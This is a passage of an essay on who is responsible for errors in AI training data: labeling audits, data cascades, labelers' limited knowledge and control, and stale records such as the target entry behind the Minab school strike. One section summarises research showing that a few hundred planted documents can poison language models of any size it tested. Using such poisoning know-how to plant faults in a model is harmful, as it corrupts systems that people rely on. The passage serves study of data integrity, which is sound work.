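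In practice, labelers tend to make the same mistakes. *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues, 2025) collects accounts from 20 experts at six companies and four research institutes of how labeling for driver-assistance systems and self-driving cars goes wrong. One recalled uncertainty about whether to label a pedestrian on a scooter. A quality expert said teams had no feedback loop for correcting their approach, so "mistakes get repeated".

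A suggestion on a labeler's screen can have a similar effect. In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) showed people objects in photographs, sometimes with a suggested category and sometimes without. In some collections, people chose the suggested category more often when they saw the suggestion, though in one set of street scenes the effect was weak or absent. Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026) reviewed 346 papers on labeling in *The Consensus Trap* and report the same tendency when a machine makes the suggestion, as is now common. Having three people label the same item therefore protects much less against errors if they all accept the same plausible suggestion than if they start with a blank box.

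A run-time record, such as the weight the clerk entered, usually has no other records to offset it, so one wrong entry can decide a case by itself. The measure applies to one outcome at a time, so the clerk and the manager who wrote the labeling guide can both score 1, even though the gap in the guide could affect far more patients.

### How often labels are wrong

The best evidence on how often labelers err comes from audits of test sets, the labeled examples that developers use to measure how well a model works. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) audited ten popular test sets in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*. They used models to flag examples whose labels looked wrong, then had five paid workers review each flagged example (or, for the two largest sets, each example in a sample). The researchers counted a label as an error if fewer than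 three of the five workers supported it.

About half of the flagged labels were wrong, which put the average error rate at 3.3% or more. Rates for individual datasets ranged from 0.15% for a set of handwritten digits to about 10% for a huge collection of doodles. In ImageNet, a set of photographs long used to test image recognition, Northcutt and colleagues found 2,916 errors among 50,000 labels, or about 6%. These figures are minimums because the workers never saw the errors that the models had failed to flag. Northcutt and colleagues also concluded that most of the errors were systematic, as one would expect if labelers shared misunderstandings rather than slipping at random.

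More thorough checks of ImageNet have found more errors. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) uses a new relabeling in which people drew a box around every noticeable object in each photograph. By that standard, 11.1% of the original labels are wrong, compared with 15.7% by an older relabeling. The two relabelings agree on whether the original label is right for only 86% of the images.

Some of the apparent errors are disagreements among the people correcting the labels. Munir and colleagues argue that taking a majority vote treats honest disagreement as noise. This is more of a problem when deciding whether a joke is offensive than when telling a lorry from a van. Still, anyone who blames a labeler for an error first needs to establish that the item had a correct label.

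Guo also shows how a curator's single selection rule can concentrate labelers' mistakes. Researchers who want a harder test often keep only the images that existing models get wrong. This rule also selects mislabeled images, because a correct prediction is scored as wrong when the label is wrong. Guo ran 66 image classifiers on ImageNet and examined the 1,892 images on which every classifier disagreed with the label. Of the images that the relabelers could decide, 61% had a wrong label. In ImageNet-Hard, a published test made of difficult images, the answer key has no correct answer for 32% of the images taken from ImageNet.

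Most labeling errors in street scenes and everyday photographs are omissions. Penquitt and colleagues had four well-known collections relabeled, with at least 11 people judging each object. They found 40% more objects in one collection and 60% more in another. Many of the extra objects were small, partly hidden, or in areas the original makers had decided to ignore. Labels with the wrong category were rare, below 1% in three of the four collections.

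When a majority decides, a labeler's responsibility falls as more of her colleagues make the same mistake. But in the first stage of Penquitt and colleagues' procedure, several people look at the same image in turn and add whatever the others have missed. If they all overlook a cyclist, each has a responsibility score of 1, because any one of them could have added her to the list (assuming the later stages would have kept her). Chockler and Halpern make a similar point about a bottle that breaks only if two rocks hit it. Each thrower scores 1, but would score 1/2 if one rock were enough and both hit at once.

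Audits measure how often labelers are wrong, but not how much their errors matter. Penquitt and colleagues found that correcting the labels changed models' scores but mostly not their ranking. When Guo rescored models on the ImageNet part of ImageNet-Hard, the best model's accuracy changed by about one percentage point, and models in the top ten moved no more than two places. But Northcutt and colleagues found that larger models tend to reproduce systematic labeling errors more closely than smaller ones, so they score higher than smaller models on the original labels and lower on the corrected labels for the same images.

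### Mistakes that spread

In *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work*, Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues (2021) interviewed 53 people, mainly in India, the United States, and East and West Africa, who were building AI for purposes such as diagnosing disease and preventing poaching. They call a problem with data that causes further problems downstream a "data cascade". Of the people interviewed, 92% had experienced at least one cascade and 45.3% two or more.

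The most common trigger, reported by 54.7% of participants, was the difference between tidy training data and the physical world. Models trained on clean images to detect eye disease failed when the images had specks of dust on them. One participant said that with a drop of oil on an image, a model "can easily get confused that an out-of-focus image is cancer". The technician who should have wiped the lens is then in the same position as the clerk, because one bad input can decide a patient's result.

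A further 43.4% described cascades that began because developers didn't know enough about the subject. A team in India predicted where poachers would strike, and wildlife patrols told them the locations were wrong. Most of the actual attacks were missing from the data. Someone working on insurance said that 10–15% of past decisions on claims were wrong, and that "there is no way to go back in historical data to correct". The claims handlers probably didn't expect their decisions to be used to train an AI system.

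Conflicting incentives accounted for cascades in 32.1% of interviews and poor documentation in 20.8%. In one wildlife project, field workers kept forgetting to reset a GPS app, so it recorded their position every hour instead of every five minutes and the data was useless. A robotics team lost four months of medical data because notes were missing and a collaborator had changed the format. A small contribution can also prevent a loss. A team working at sea saved a large part of its dataset because a note of when someone had taken a lunch break helped it diagnose a fault in the data.

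Some cascades took two or three years to discover, by which time it may be hard to find the person who made the original mistake. The 92% figure isn't an estimate for all AI projects, because the researchers recruited people partly through their own contacts and relied on those people's memories. They also spoke to the people building the models rather than the nurses and rangers who collected the data, and a ranger might have explained the GPS settings differently.

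### When a few documents are enough

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that a person's influence doesn't always shrink as the training data grow. Their study, by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, concerned *data poisoning*, which means deliberately placing harmful examples in the data a model learns from. Earlier researchers had generally assumed that an attacker would need to control a certain percentage of the data.

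Researchers trained 72 language models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). About 250 planted documents were enough to give a model of any of these sizes a simple fault, even though the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. A hundred documents were not enough. According to Anthropic, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

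Under Chockler and Halpern's measure, a person's responsibility depends on how many of the documents they wrote. If the true threshold were 200, 250 people who each contributed one document would score 1/51 each, while one person who wrote all 250 would score 1. Careless labelers are more like the 250 contributors, and their individual effect is perhaps even weaker, because their scattered errors don't all push the model in the same direction. Someone who writes a bad labeling guide is more like the person who wrote all 250 documents, even though they mean no harm.

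The result involved a low-stakes fault, and Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more complicated behaviour. Later training also affects the outcome. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) reports an experiment in which planted text made models favour one option over another. Further training to follow instructions weakened the effect. The smallest model, with 65 million parameters, kept about 40% of it, but models with 709 million and 1.3 billion kept less than 15%. These are all small models, but if the pattern holds for larger ones, people who prepare the examples for the last stage of training can undo much of what someone did at the first without knowing about it.

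### Tracing an output back to the training data

To apply these ideas to a real model, researchers have to find out which training examples affected its output. The direct way is to remove an example, train the model again and see whether the output changes. This takes far too much computation for large models, so researchers estimate the effect instead. One family of methods looks at how each example changes the model's parameters, and gives the example a high score if that change makes a particular output more likely. Other methods just look for training examples that resemble the output, in their wording or in how the model represents them internally.

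Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested methods for tracing what a language model has learned back to its training documents. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, they taught a model invented facts, so they knew exactly which documents it had learned each fact from. When one document taught each fact, a method called TRAK found the right document about 90% of the time. When 50 documents taught each fact, it found fewer than 10% of them. A second method's success rate fell from 70% to 45%. Plain word-matching did well in both cases because the invented facts contained distinctive words.

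Yu and colleagues attribute much of the failure to how the methods combine the contributions of individual words. Only a few words in a document state the fact, and averaging over the whole document dilutes their contribution. The standard calculation also multiplies each word's contribution by 1 − p, where p is the probability that the trained model gives to that word. If the model has learned the word so well that p is 0.99, only 1% of its contribution remains, so the sources of well-learned facts are harder to find. Removing that factor and counting only the highest-scoring words raised the share of correct documents found by 35 to 72 percentage points.

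Tracing will probably keep improving, but even a perfect method would run into the problem of the 11–0 vote. If any one of the 50 documents would have been enough to teach the fact, removing just one would not change the outcome, and each has a degree of responsibility of 1/50.

Different training data attribution methods also give different answers. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods on seven models and five tasks. Methods of the same kind agreed moderately well, but methods of different kinds agreed little, and the level of agreement depended on the task. In a dispute, a developer and a labeling firm that blamed each other might each find a method whose results supported its case.

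Some tools trace an output by searching for similar training text instead of measuring what caused it. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a model designed to be easy to understand, but its developers still use this method because calculating the effect of removing an example is intractable at that scale. A document can resemble an output without having influenced it. According to *DebugLM* (2026), tracing also becomes unstable when developers train a model in several stages, as they usually do now. In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026), Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues offer a method that outperforms earlier ones, but they say that finding the most influential training data "remains a fundamental open problem".

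Run-time input is much easier to trace than training data. *Tracing the Data Trail* (2026), a survey, contrasts inferring a source from a trained model with matching an answer exactly to its source, which is possible when a system looks up documents to answer a question. If the hospital keeps its logs, it can find the clerk's 154 in minutes.

Finding a training example identifies a person only if someone recorded who collected it, who labeled it and who decided to include it, and often nobody did. Margaret Mitchell, who used to lead Google's Ethical AI research group, told Communications of the ACM in about 2021 that "there isn't a way to trace back problematic sources" in many datasets. Saeeda and colleagues heard similar complaints about labeling tools. Where a majority chose the label, the record may also need to show how each person voted, because an outvoted labeler may have been right.

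In the letter case, an investigator with good records and a perfect tracing method would get from the woman's letter to the 300 letters marked routine, and from there to the sixty labelers. Tracing would not lead to the guide, because the guide was never in the training data. To find it, the investigator would have to notice that all sixty had made the same mistake and ask them what they had been told.

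## What data labelers know and control

The sixty labelers in the letter case put urgent letters in the routine pile because nobody had told them what "2WW" meant. Whether that excuses them depends on whether they should have found out and what they could have done if they had.

### When not knowing is an excuse

Ignorance excuses a labeler if she had no reason to think she was missing anything. For example, if she saw "2WW" once, in a row of reference numbers at the top of a letter, she could reasonably take it for another one.

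A colleague who saw it on forty letters and had a supervisor to ask should have asked. Philosophers call ignorance that results from this kind of failure "culpable ignorance". She is to blame for the wrong labels only because they followed from her failure to ask.

Suppose another labeler did ask, and the supervisor replied that the client didn't allow staff to discuss the letters. The client imposed the labeler's ignorance, so it excuses her, and whoever withheld the answer becomes responsible for the mistakes it would have prevented.

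She does learn from the refusal that there is something she doesn't know. She can keep guessing or stop, and how much we can reasonably expect of her depends on what she would lose by stopping. It's therefore hard to judge what labelers ought to know without looking at how much control they have.

A labeler may know how to label without knowing what the labels are for. Someone can draw perfect boxes around pedestrians without knowing whether the boxes will help cars avoid pedestrians or help the police follow them. Not knowing the purpose may not make her labels worse, as not knowing how to label would, but it may lead her to contribute to a project she would have refused to work on.

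### What clients tell labelers

Saeeda and colleagues found that labelers in the car industry often don't know what their labels are for. They interviewed 20 experts between October 2024 and April 2025 and sorted the labeling problems the experts described into 18 types. Six types concern missing data or missing checks, five concern inaccurate labels, and seven concern inconsistency, including "lack of purpose knowledge". A machine learning expert at a safety-software company said labelers often told them they could do better "if we knew what this was supposed to train for".

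Knowing a system's purpose helps labelers apply vague instructions. Under one set of guidelines, labelers had to mark "relevant" pedestrians, but the term wasn't strictly defined. A man standing at the kerb is highly relevant to an emergency braking system and hardly relevant to software that reads road signs. A labeler who doesn't know which of these she is helping to build can only guess, and the next labeler may guess differently.

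Sometimes a client's explanation doesn't reach labelers intact. A researcher said that carmakers' requirements may not go directly to suppliers, and that the instructions are incomplete or altered by the time labelers get them. Other clients explain too much. An expert at a labeling company complained of 140-page guidelines. It's fair to expect a labeler to know a rule deep in such a document only if somebody pays her to read that far. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, which draws on more than 50 interviews with contractors for the data company Outlier and its competitors, reports that Outlier mostly doesn't pay for time spent in training and meetings.

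Saeeda and colleagues mainly interviewed engineers, researchers and quality specialists, so most of what they report about labelers' ignorance is second-hand. They also dropped any problem that came up three times or fewer. Their list of problems therefore shows what experts complain about, which may differ from what goes wrong most often.

Clients may also fail to warn labelers about what they will see. For *Locating Risk*, Qian, Shaw and colleagues (2025) interviewed 23 people, 16 from industry and seven from universities, who design tasks involving material such as hate speech and violence. These designers post their tasks on crowdsourcing platforms, where people sign up for small paid jobs. The interviews covered risks to workers' well-being, not what the finished system would do, but they show how much designers can leave out of what they tell workers.

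The designers had no shared standard for informing workers about harmful content. One assumed that most workers were used to it and were "not getting new revelations about how the internet works". Another listed keywords such as "toxicity" and left workers to draw their own conclusions. A third learned how upsetting the material was when a worker wrote that it had given him post-traumatic stress disorder. One designer in industry said that nobody at the company would face consequences for failing to inform workers.

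Some designers had a better reason for saying little. If a researcher wants to know whether people notice bias in job adverts, telling them to expect it may change what they notice. Others thought warnings would put people off and slow the work down. But withholding a warning can also make the data worse. One designer noticed that workers who hadn't been properly warned gave more short, vague answers.

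A designer who withholds information from workers to get unprompted answers can't fairly blame them for not knowing it. This seems true even if the designer had a good reason for withholding it. The designers in this study had agreed to talk for at least an hour about how they treat workers, so they may be more careful than most.

Platforms also often hide the client's identity. Tech Policy Press' *Data Work Is Too Secretive. Big Tech Should Be Held Accountable* reports that job listings very commonly give a project a nickname and omit the final client, and that workers often have to sign an agreement not to discuss the work outside the platform. Such agreements make it harder for workers to find out what a strange task is for, because the easiest way is to discuss it with other people doing it. Koebler (2026), in *'AI Is African Intelligence'*, reports that Kenya's Data Labelers Association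 lists ending these agreements among its aims. He adds that opaque algorithms largely manage these workers, so a labeler with a question may have no supervisor to ask.

### Labelers who found out later

Some labelers have learned years later that their work may have helped an army or a police force. In an early case, Google hired gig workers through a company called Figure Eight for Project Maven, in which it helped the US Defense Department develop AI to analyse drone footage. Gizmodo, citing the Intercept, reports that a Figure Eight account executive said the workers had no idea they were working for either Google or the military.

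Appen, an Australian company with about a million workers, held US military contracts worth $17 million between 2005 and 2020. The Pulitzer Center's *Gig Workers in Africa Have Been Helping the US Military* (2026) describes Ismail (not his real name), who had left Somalia as a child and was living in a refugee camp in Kenya. Between 2015 and 2018 he transcribed two-minute Somali recordings for Appen, such as one of someone in a market and another of someone worrying about security in the city. If he made a mistake, the recording came back to him. He and his friends wondered what the work was for, but the platform hid even the project manager's name.

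Appen had sold the military a database of Somali telephone conversations, and the US was fighting in Somalia at the time. But the reporters couldn't establish whether Ismail's recordings went to the military, and Appen didn't answer their questions. The nine former Appen managers they interviewed all said the company closely guarded the details of its military projects. One, who managed teams of Somali transcribers, knew that some of his projects were for military agencies and thought most of them were peaceful. On one project he felt very much as if he was "part of a war somewhere", but he couldn't get further answers.

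Workers on another platform, Toloka, had more information. Toloka told them little about what the tasks were for, but they could often see which company had requested them. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Paid pennies to train tools of repression* (2024) found that workers had drawn boxes around human bodies, and sent in photographs of their own faces, for the Russian companies NTechLab and Tevian, which both supply software for Moscow's surveillance cameras. After the death of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny, the police detained at least 19 people whom the city's surveillance systems had identified. One worker in India was concerned when he learned what NTechLab did, and said that "nobody knows how they are training the data."

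Kauffman (2026), in *Done Data Work?*, describes becoming suspicious of a task while she was working on it. She had taken jobs on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing platform, while recovering from health problems. Her favourites came from a client called GeoHIVE, which asked her to find whales, nesting cranes and Galápagos tortoises in aerial and satellite photographs. One day the instructions asked for border crossings instead, and the examples were footpaths and tyre tracks in a desert. She did a few, trying to tell herself that the work might help people who needed water, and then stopped working on the task. She looked up the client and found that its owner, Maxar, had contracts with the US Departments of Defense and Homeland Security, but she never learned what happened to her labels.

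### Were they complicit?

A person is complicit in someone else's wrongdoing if she contributes to it and knows, or at least should know, what she is contributing to. The Maven workers and Ismail don't meet this condition. Ismail was curious, but he had no way to find out what the recordings were for and no particular reason to think they were for a war. It would be odd to think worse of him if Appen turned out to have sold them to the Air Force.

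The Toloka workers could have searched for the client's name online. But Toloka also handled tasks for self-driving car companies and online shops, and drawing a box around a pedestrian is the same task whoever the client is. If a task pays two cents and takes thirty seconds, a worker who spends ten minutes searching loses forty cents, the pay for twenty tasks. It doesn't seem reasonable to expect workers to research every client without a reason for suspicion. They had somewhat less of an excuse after July 2023, when the EU sanctioned both companies for their part in the repression of protesters, because a quick search might then have been enough to alert them. The Bureau found some evidence that tasks for NTechLab continued after that date.

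Toloka has a much weaker excuse than its workers, because it can research a client once on behalf of all of them. It told the Bureau that its Russian subsidiary held the contracts and that the volume of work was immaterial while it moved Russian clients to a separate platform. It also said that it doesn't work with companies that use it for unethical purposes, but that claim is believable only if somebody at Toloka checks what clients use it for.

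Kauffman did about as much as anyone could ask. Another labeler who had the same suspicion and carried on for a year would be harder to excuse, though that would depend largely on whether she had other work. If the labels helped the border police, she wouldn't be excused by the fact that somebody else would have marked those footpaths, for the reason Thompson gives. The Appen manager is in a similar position. He knew more than Ismail and could probably have found another job more easily, so he bears more blame if the project he worried about was wrong.

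These judgements assume that the client did something wrong, which people will dispute. Some labelers would be glad to help their country's air force or border police, but they could still complain that nobody had asked them. Pennington's *Low-paid workers unknowingly helped Google build controversial AI for military drones* quotes the sociologist Juliet Schor, who thinks workers should have a right to know what they are working on, especially if it is morally or politically controversial.

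People may feel bad about what they helped to do even if they aren't to blame. Kauffman writes of "overwhelming regret and sadness". Joan Kinyua, president of the Data Labelers Association, told the Bureau's reporters that when workers find out what a project was for, "you're going to continue blaming yourself". The philosopher Bernard Williams called this kind of feeling agent-regret. His example was a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own and feels worse than any bystander could. We'd try to console the driver, but we'd think it strange if he felt nothing. Such regret doesn't make the driver guilty or Kauffman complicit.

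Kauffman accepts that some work has to be secret. She points out that platforms already ask workers what music they like and which phone they own, and use the answers to decide which tasks to offer them. The platforms could also let workers opt out of projects that build weapons or surveillance systems, without revealing anything about a particular project.

An opt-out box for workers seems a good idea, but workers might fear losing other jobs if they tick it. The firm also may not know what the data will be used for. Appen built a catalogue of speech recordings and sold them on, so a transcript made for one purpose could later serve another. The opt-out would therefore have to cover later sales as well.

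### Who decides what the labels can be

Even a well-informed labeler can choose only among the labels on her screen. *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (2020), by Milagros Miceli, Martin Schuessler and Tianling Yang, draws on several weeks of fieldwork at two image-labeling companies. Other researchers had mostly looked for the source of bad labels in the labelers' own opinions. Miceli and her colleagues found that people above the labelers, particularly clients, decided the categories, and that labelers largely took them for granted. As a blunter example, Williams and Miceli quote an instruction from later research that workers standing in for software had to "think and act like machines".

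The categories imposed on labelers can be incomplete. Saeeda and colleagues interviewed an expert whose team used a list of categories from the United States that didn't include trams. A labeler who sees a tram on a European street can call it a bus or a train or leave it out, all of which are wrong. She can only do better if the software lets her report the problem and somebody reads the report.

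Written instructions can also steer labelers who seem to have a free choice. In *Don't Blame the Annotator* (2023), Mihir Parmar and colleagues studied 14 collections of questions and answers that researchers use to test language models. Crowdworkers had written the examples after reading instructions that contained a few samples, and they often repeated patterns from those samples. If every sample question begins "What is the name of", many workers will start theirs that way too. The models' scores then overstated their ability, because the models had learned the patterns.

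Zhu and Rzeszotarski (2024), in *Get Their Hands Dirty, Not Mine*, argue that designers often misjudge how much freedom a task gives workers. Their example is SQuAD, a well-known reading test for AI. Its makers wanted varied questions, so they told workers to use their own words. But they also asked for five questions on each of many similar Wikipedia passages and gave workers little reason to be inventive. Workers took shortcuts, and the test came out easier than intended. A strict manual can have the opposite problem and leave labelers more freedom than its writer intended, because they still have to decide how its rules apply.

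Some people have even less control because they don't know they are labeling. Zhu and Rzeszotarski describe a dataset that treats upvotes on the website Reddit as a record of which of two answers people prefer. Voters could upvote as many answers as they liked, for any reason, including that an answer was funny. The researchers who turned these votes into choices between answers are responsible for the information lost in doing so.

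### Disagreement and its causes

Two labelers can disagree even if neither made a mistake. In *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) reviewed 132 publications and interviewed ten people who had labeled data, nine of whom had also managed labeling projects. They identified five sources of trouble in labeling: error, ambiguity, impossibility, subjectivity and the labeler's identity.

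All five could occur in the letter case. A labeler who misreads "urgent" as "not urgent" has made an error. If the guide says to mark "serious" letters urgent but doesn't say whether chronic pain is serious, the instruction is ambiguous. If the scan has cut off the second page, the task is impossible. Two careful people may disagree about how worried a doctor sounds, because that is a subjective judgement. A former nurse may see something in the letter that a former accountant doesn't.

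Only the misreading is plausibly the labeler's fault. Harvey and colleagues say that the five cases can look alike in the finished data but often need different remedies. Telling labelers to concentrate, for example, won't restore the missing page. Harvey and colleagues also warn against treating agreement as proof that labels are right, since a majority vote can't correct a bad guide.

The interviews are a small supplement to the published research. All ten interviewees held research roles in North America, and half worked on legal projects, so they probably had more freedom to question instructions than someone labeling street scenes for a few cents each.

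The method of scoring labelers can also suppress disagreement. Munir and colleagues reviewed 346 conference papers published between 2020 and 2025 and found that projects often choose labelers by their past accuracy, their speed and how rarely they disagree with others. Workers in insecure jobs therefore learn to give the answer they think the client wants, because an honest but unusual answer may cost them money. If only a minority of labelers know what "2WW" means, such a system would penalise them for labeling it correctly.

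The review also reports that groups of labelers differ on more subjective work. Labelers are more likely to flag hate speech that targets their own race, and women see risks in street photographs that men miss. If the person who combines the labels discards one group's answers, the labelers aren't at fault, because they gave the judgement they were asked for.

### The dispute over annotator bias

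Researchers use the term "annotator bias" when labels reflect the habits or opinions of the people who made them. In a 2022 paper, Milagros Miceli, Julian Posada and Tianling Yang asked why people talk about bias when they mean power. They argued that the term draws attention to labelers, who have the least influence over the data, and away from the clients who set the categories and the pay.

Clients seem quick to suspect workers. *The Problems with Proxies* (Rothschild, Wang and colleagues, 2024) draws on 52 interviews that graduate students conducted with people who had posted data tasks on platforms such as Mechanical Turk. When these clients mentioned the workers behind a dataset, they typically blamed them as "bad actors" or as a source of corrupted data. They screened workers with their own qualification tests, some reasonable and some arbitrary. Rothschild and colleagues argue that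 these tests may not measure what clients think they do, so a client may reject a good labeler and assume that those who pass are good.

Labelers sometimes cause bad labels. Zhu and Rzeszotarski list spamming, carelessness and shortcuts among the faults that researchers have documented, along with designers' faults such as low pay and confusing instructions. They call the area between the two a grey zone, which includes the ambiguity of language. They compare labeling to a chain of steps in which any one failure is enough to ruin the result, so even good instructions won't help if a labeler clicks at random.

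A useful test is to imagine replacing the labeler with another competent person who has the same guide, time and pay. If the replacement would probably make the same mistake, the fault is in the task. By this test, none of the sixty labelers is to blame for misunderstanding "2WW". A labeler would be at fault for marking a letter routine when the guide said in bold type that such letters were urgent.

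The labeler's background complicates the test. A booking clerk would have recognised the abbreviation, so in one sense the labelers' lack of booking experience caused the error. But the firm chose them, and the developer accepted them. A labeler can be the source of a bias without being to blame for it. The two sides of the dispute often address different questions, so researchers who measure annotator bias may be right about where it comes from, while Miceli is right about who could have prevented it.

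Rothschild and colleagues want clients to treat labelers as experts who know the data better than anyone. If that's right, labelers must sometimes be able to exercise judgement well or badly, unlike the machine that Miceli's workers had to imitate. We therefore can't excuse everything labelers do because of their instructions.

### Guessing, cheating and chatbots

A labeler who guesses because the guide doesn't cover the case has done nothing wrong, particularly if the software won't let her move on without an answer. She might be slightly at fault if she could have pressed a button marked "unsure" and didn't, but that depends on what happens when people press it. If the firm counts it as an unfinished task, the button gives her little real alternative to guessing.

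Labelers probably guess to save time more often when the pay is poor. Kauffman's border-crossing tasks paid 25 to 65 cents for a set of 10 to 15 photographs. At 40 cents a set, she would have had to finish 25 sets an hour to earn $10. That leaves 10 to 14 seconds per photograph, which makes it difficult to search the desert for footpaths.

The effect of pay on quality is less clear, however. In two experiments on Mechanical Turk, Winter Mason and Duncan Watts found that workers who earned more per task did more tasks but didn't do them any better (*Financial Incentives and the "Performance of Crowds"*, 2009). This counts against the simple view that low pay causes bad labeling. But Mason and Watts varied payments for small tasks, not workers' livelihoods, so their results don't settle what we can expect of someone whose rent depends on working fast.

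The threat of rejection may matter as much as the rate of pay. On many platforms, a client can reject finished work, and the worker then isn't paid for it. Her rating may also fall, which limits how many jobs she can get and what kind. Qian and colleagues note that Mechanical Turk gives workers no equivalent way to rate clients. Rothschild and colleagues describe clients who reject good work in bulk to avoid paying for it. A worker who has been treated this way has less reason to take care and more reason to hide her doubts.

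Workers can also lose money by leaving a task. One designer in Qian and colleagues' study told workers that quitting midway wouldn't count against them, but those who quit weren't paid for the task. Stanford HAI's *Exploring the Complex Ethical Challenges of Data Annotation* (2024) reports that a worker unexpectedly had to classify images of suicide. People whose main income comes from labeling often feel they can't choose another project, because the disturbing one may pay best.

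Several of Saeeda and colleagues' experts thought that fatigue and time pressure made labels worse. This is very likely, but they gave no figures, so we can't use their accounts to determine how much of a particular labeler's carelessness was due to time pressure.

Some labelers now hand the task to a chatbot. In 2023 Veniamin Veselovsky, Manoel Horta Ribeiro and Robert West asked Mechanical Turk workers to summarise research abstracts. From the workers' keystrokes and the style of their text, they estimated that between 33% and 46% had used a chatbot, though the sample was only a few dozen people. In a follow-up on a similar task, the group estimated that about 30% of workers used a chatbot when the instructions didn't mention the subject. Asking workers not to use one and making it harder, for example by disabling copy and paste, cut that figure by about half. The chatbots' summaries were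 good but very similar, which is a problem for anyone paying for a range of human opinions.

These estimates suggest that a clear rule reduces chatbot use, though some of the drop came from the obstacles rather than the request. Workers who have been given no rule about chatbots may not think that using one is wrong. Zhu and Rzeszotarski imagine a labeler whose only instruction is to write something that represents "a good output from a chatbot". She might ask ChatGPT in good faith, since its answers are chatbot outputs. They contrast her with labelers who use it after the researchers have clearly told them not to. Only the labelers who were told not to use it cheated, though the researchers may have to throw away the answers in both cases.

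The case for blaming an individual is strongest when she knew the rule, could reasonably have followed it, and chose to break it. A Stanford student named Zach Robertson told the university's AI institute that he had earned $100 an hour writing difficult questions to test ChatGPT. Someone paid that rate who promised to write the questions herself, but had a chatbot write them, would have little excuse in poverty or confusion. Someone who did the same for $1 an hour, under threat of rejection, would also have broken her word, but many people would think it a smaller wrong. Both would be to blame for deceiving the client, even if the chatbot's output was correct.

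Even if a third of workers use chatbots, that doesn't establish that a particular worker cheated. Software meant to detect machine-written text can wrongly flag the work of an honest worker who writes plainly. A client who rejects her work on such evidence, without letting her reply, may be the only one who has done anything wrong.

Suppose one of the sixty labelers marked all 670 of her letters routine in forty minutes, or about three and a half seconds each. She can't have read them. She would have mislabeled the "2WW" letters even if she had read every word, but she is to blame for taking money for work she didn't do, and for any letter that a careful colleague would have marked urgent. To find her, the firm would have to check how long she spent on each letter, because her labels on the "2WW" letters are the same as her colleagues'.

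## The duty to keep records accurate and pass on corrections

Records need attention for as long as anyone relies on them, whereas a labeler is finished with a label once she submits it. The person or building a record describes can change, so an entry that was correct when a clerk typed it can become dangerous ten years later.

People can breach the duty to keep records accurate by doing nothing. Suppose a gas company keeps a map of its buried pipes. A crew may move a pipe without updating the map. A surveyor may notice the mistake and not report it. If he does report it, the manager who gets his email may not pass the correction on to the depots that use printed copies. A digger driver may see a notice that his copy is twelve years old and dig anyway.

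### Causing harm by doing nothing

It sounds odd to say that someone caused a gas explosion by not drawing a line on a map. The philosopher Sarah McGrath discusses this kind of puzzle in *Causation by Omission* (2005). In her example, Barry promises to water Alice's plant while she is away but doesn't, and it dies. Most people would say that Barry's failure killed the plant. But plenty of other people didn't water it either, and it would have lived if any of them had. McGrath's answer is that Barry's failure counts as a cause because he, unlike the others, was supposed to water the plant.

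Porter and colleagues list causing the outcome and breaching a duty as separate conditions of blame. The two are hard to separate when someone fails to act, because we need to know who had the duty before we can say who caused the harm. If the gas company never decided who should update the map, every employee can claim that, like Alice's other neighbours, they had no duty to act. The person most open to criticism is then whoever should have assigned the job.

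The duty is heavier for some people than for others. Whoever keeps a record has to look for changes even if nobody complains. Someone who stumbles on a mistake in another person's record owes less, usually just a report to the person who keeps it. Both have to try harder when more is at stake. A misspelt street name on a mailing list can wait until Monday, but a missing drug allergy can't. (Some record-keepers also have duties in law, such as American lenders that report their customers' debts to credit agencies.)

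### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab. Airwars (2026), a London group that records civilian deaths in conflicts, counts at least 157 people killed. The Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* reports that Airwars identified 123 of them as children, all aged 13 or younger. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that a US military investigation had reached the preliminary finding that American forces fired a Tomahawk cruise missile at the school by mistake while attacking the Revolutionary Guard naval base next to it.

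The school building once belonged to the base. The New York Times established from satellite images that the Iranians had fenced it off between 2013 and 2016. They had also taken down the watchtowers near it, opened three public entrances, painted a sports field on the asphalt and painted the walls blue and pink. A play area is visible on Google Earth as early as 2017, according to The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list*.

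The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which gathers intelligence for the US military, keeps a database of thousands of possible targets. Each target has a number and an agency responsible for keeping its entry up to date. A person familiar with the process told The Washington Post that the agency responsible for the school's entry was probably either the DIA itself or the intelligence staff of Central Command (Centcom), the headquarters that runs American operations in the Middle East. The entry still listed the building as a military site, which may well have been correct when the entry was first made.

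The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises a Bloomberg investigation that the Los Angeles Times carried in June 2026. Bloomberg reported that in 2019 an intelligence analyst noticed that the site had changed and recorded this in a digital tool that was not connected to the target database. Staff reviewed the building several more times, but nobody changed the entry. The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual data entry. Its automated replacement is years late, and in 2020 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, had pointed out long-standing defects.

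The Pentagon also keeps "no-strike lists" of hospitals, schools, mosques and other protected places. Wes Bryant, who joined its Civilian Protection Center of Excellence in 2024, told the Associated Press that people there knew the list was out of date. The centre's work on the list stopped when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut its staff. *Удар США по школе в Иране* ("The US strike on a school in Iran"; Калинин, 2026) cites a September Bloomberg report that the Pentagon had cut its teams for preventing civilian harm by about 90%. Centcom's own team went from ten people to one, and nobody from it checked the Minab site before the strike.

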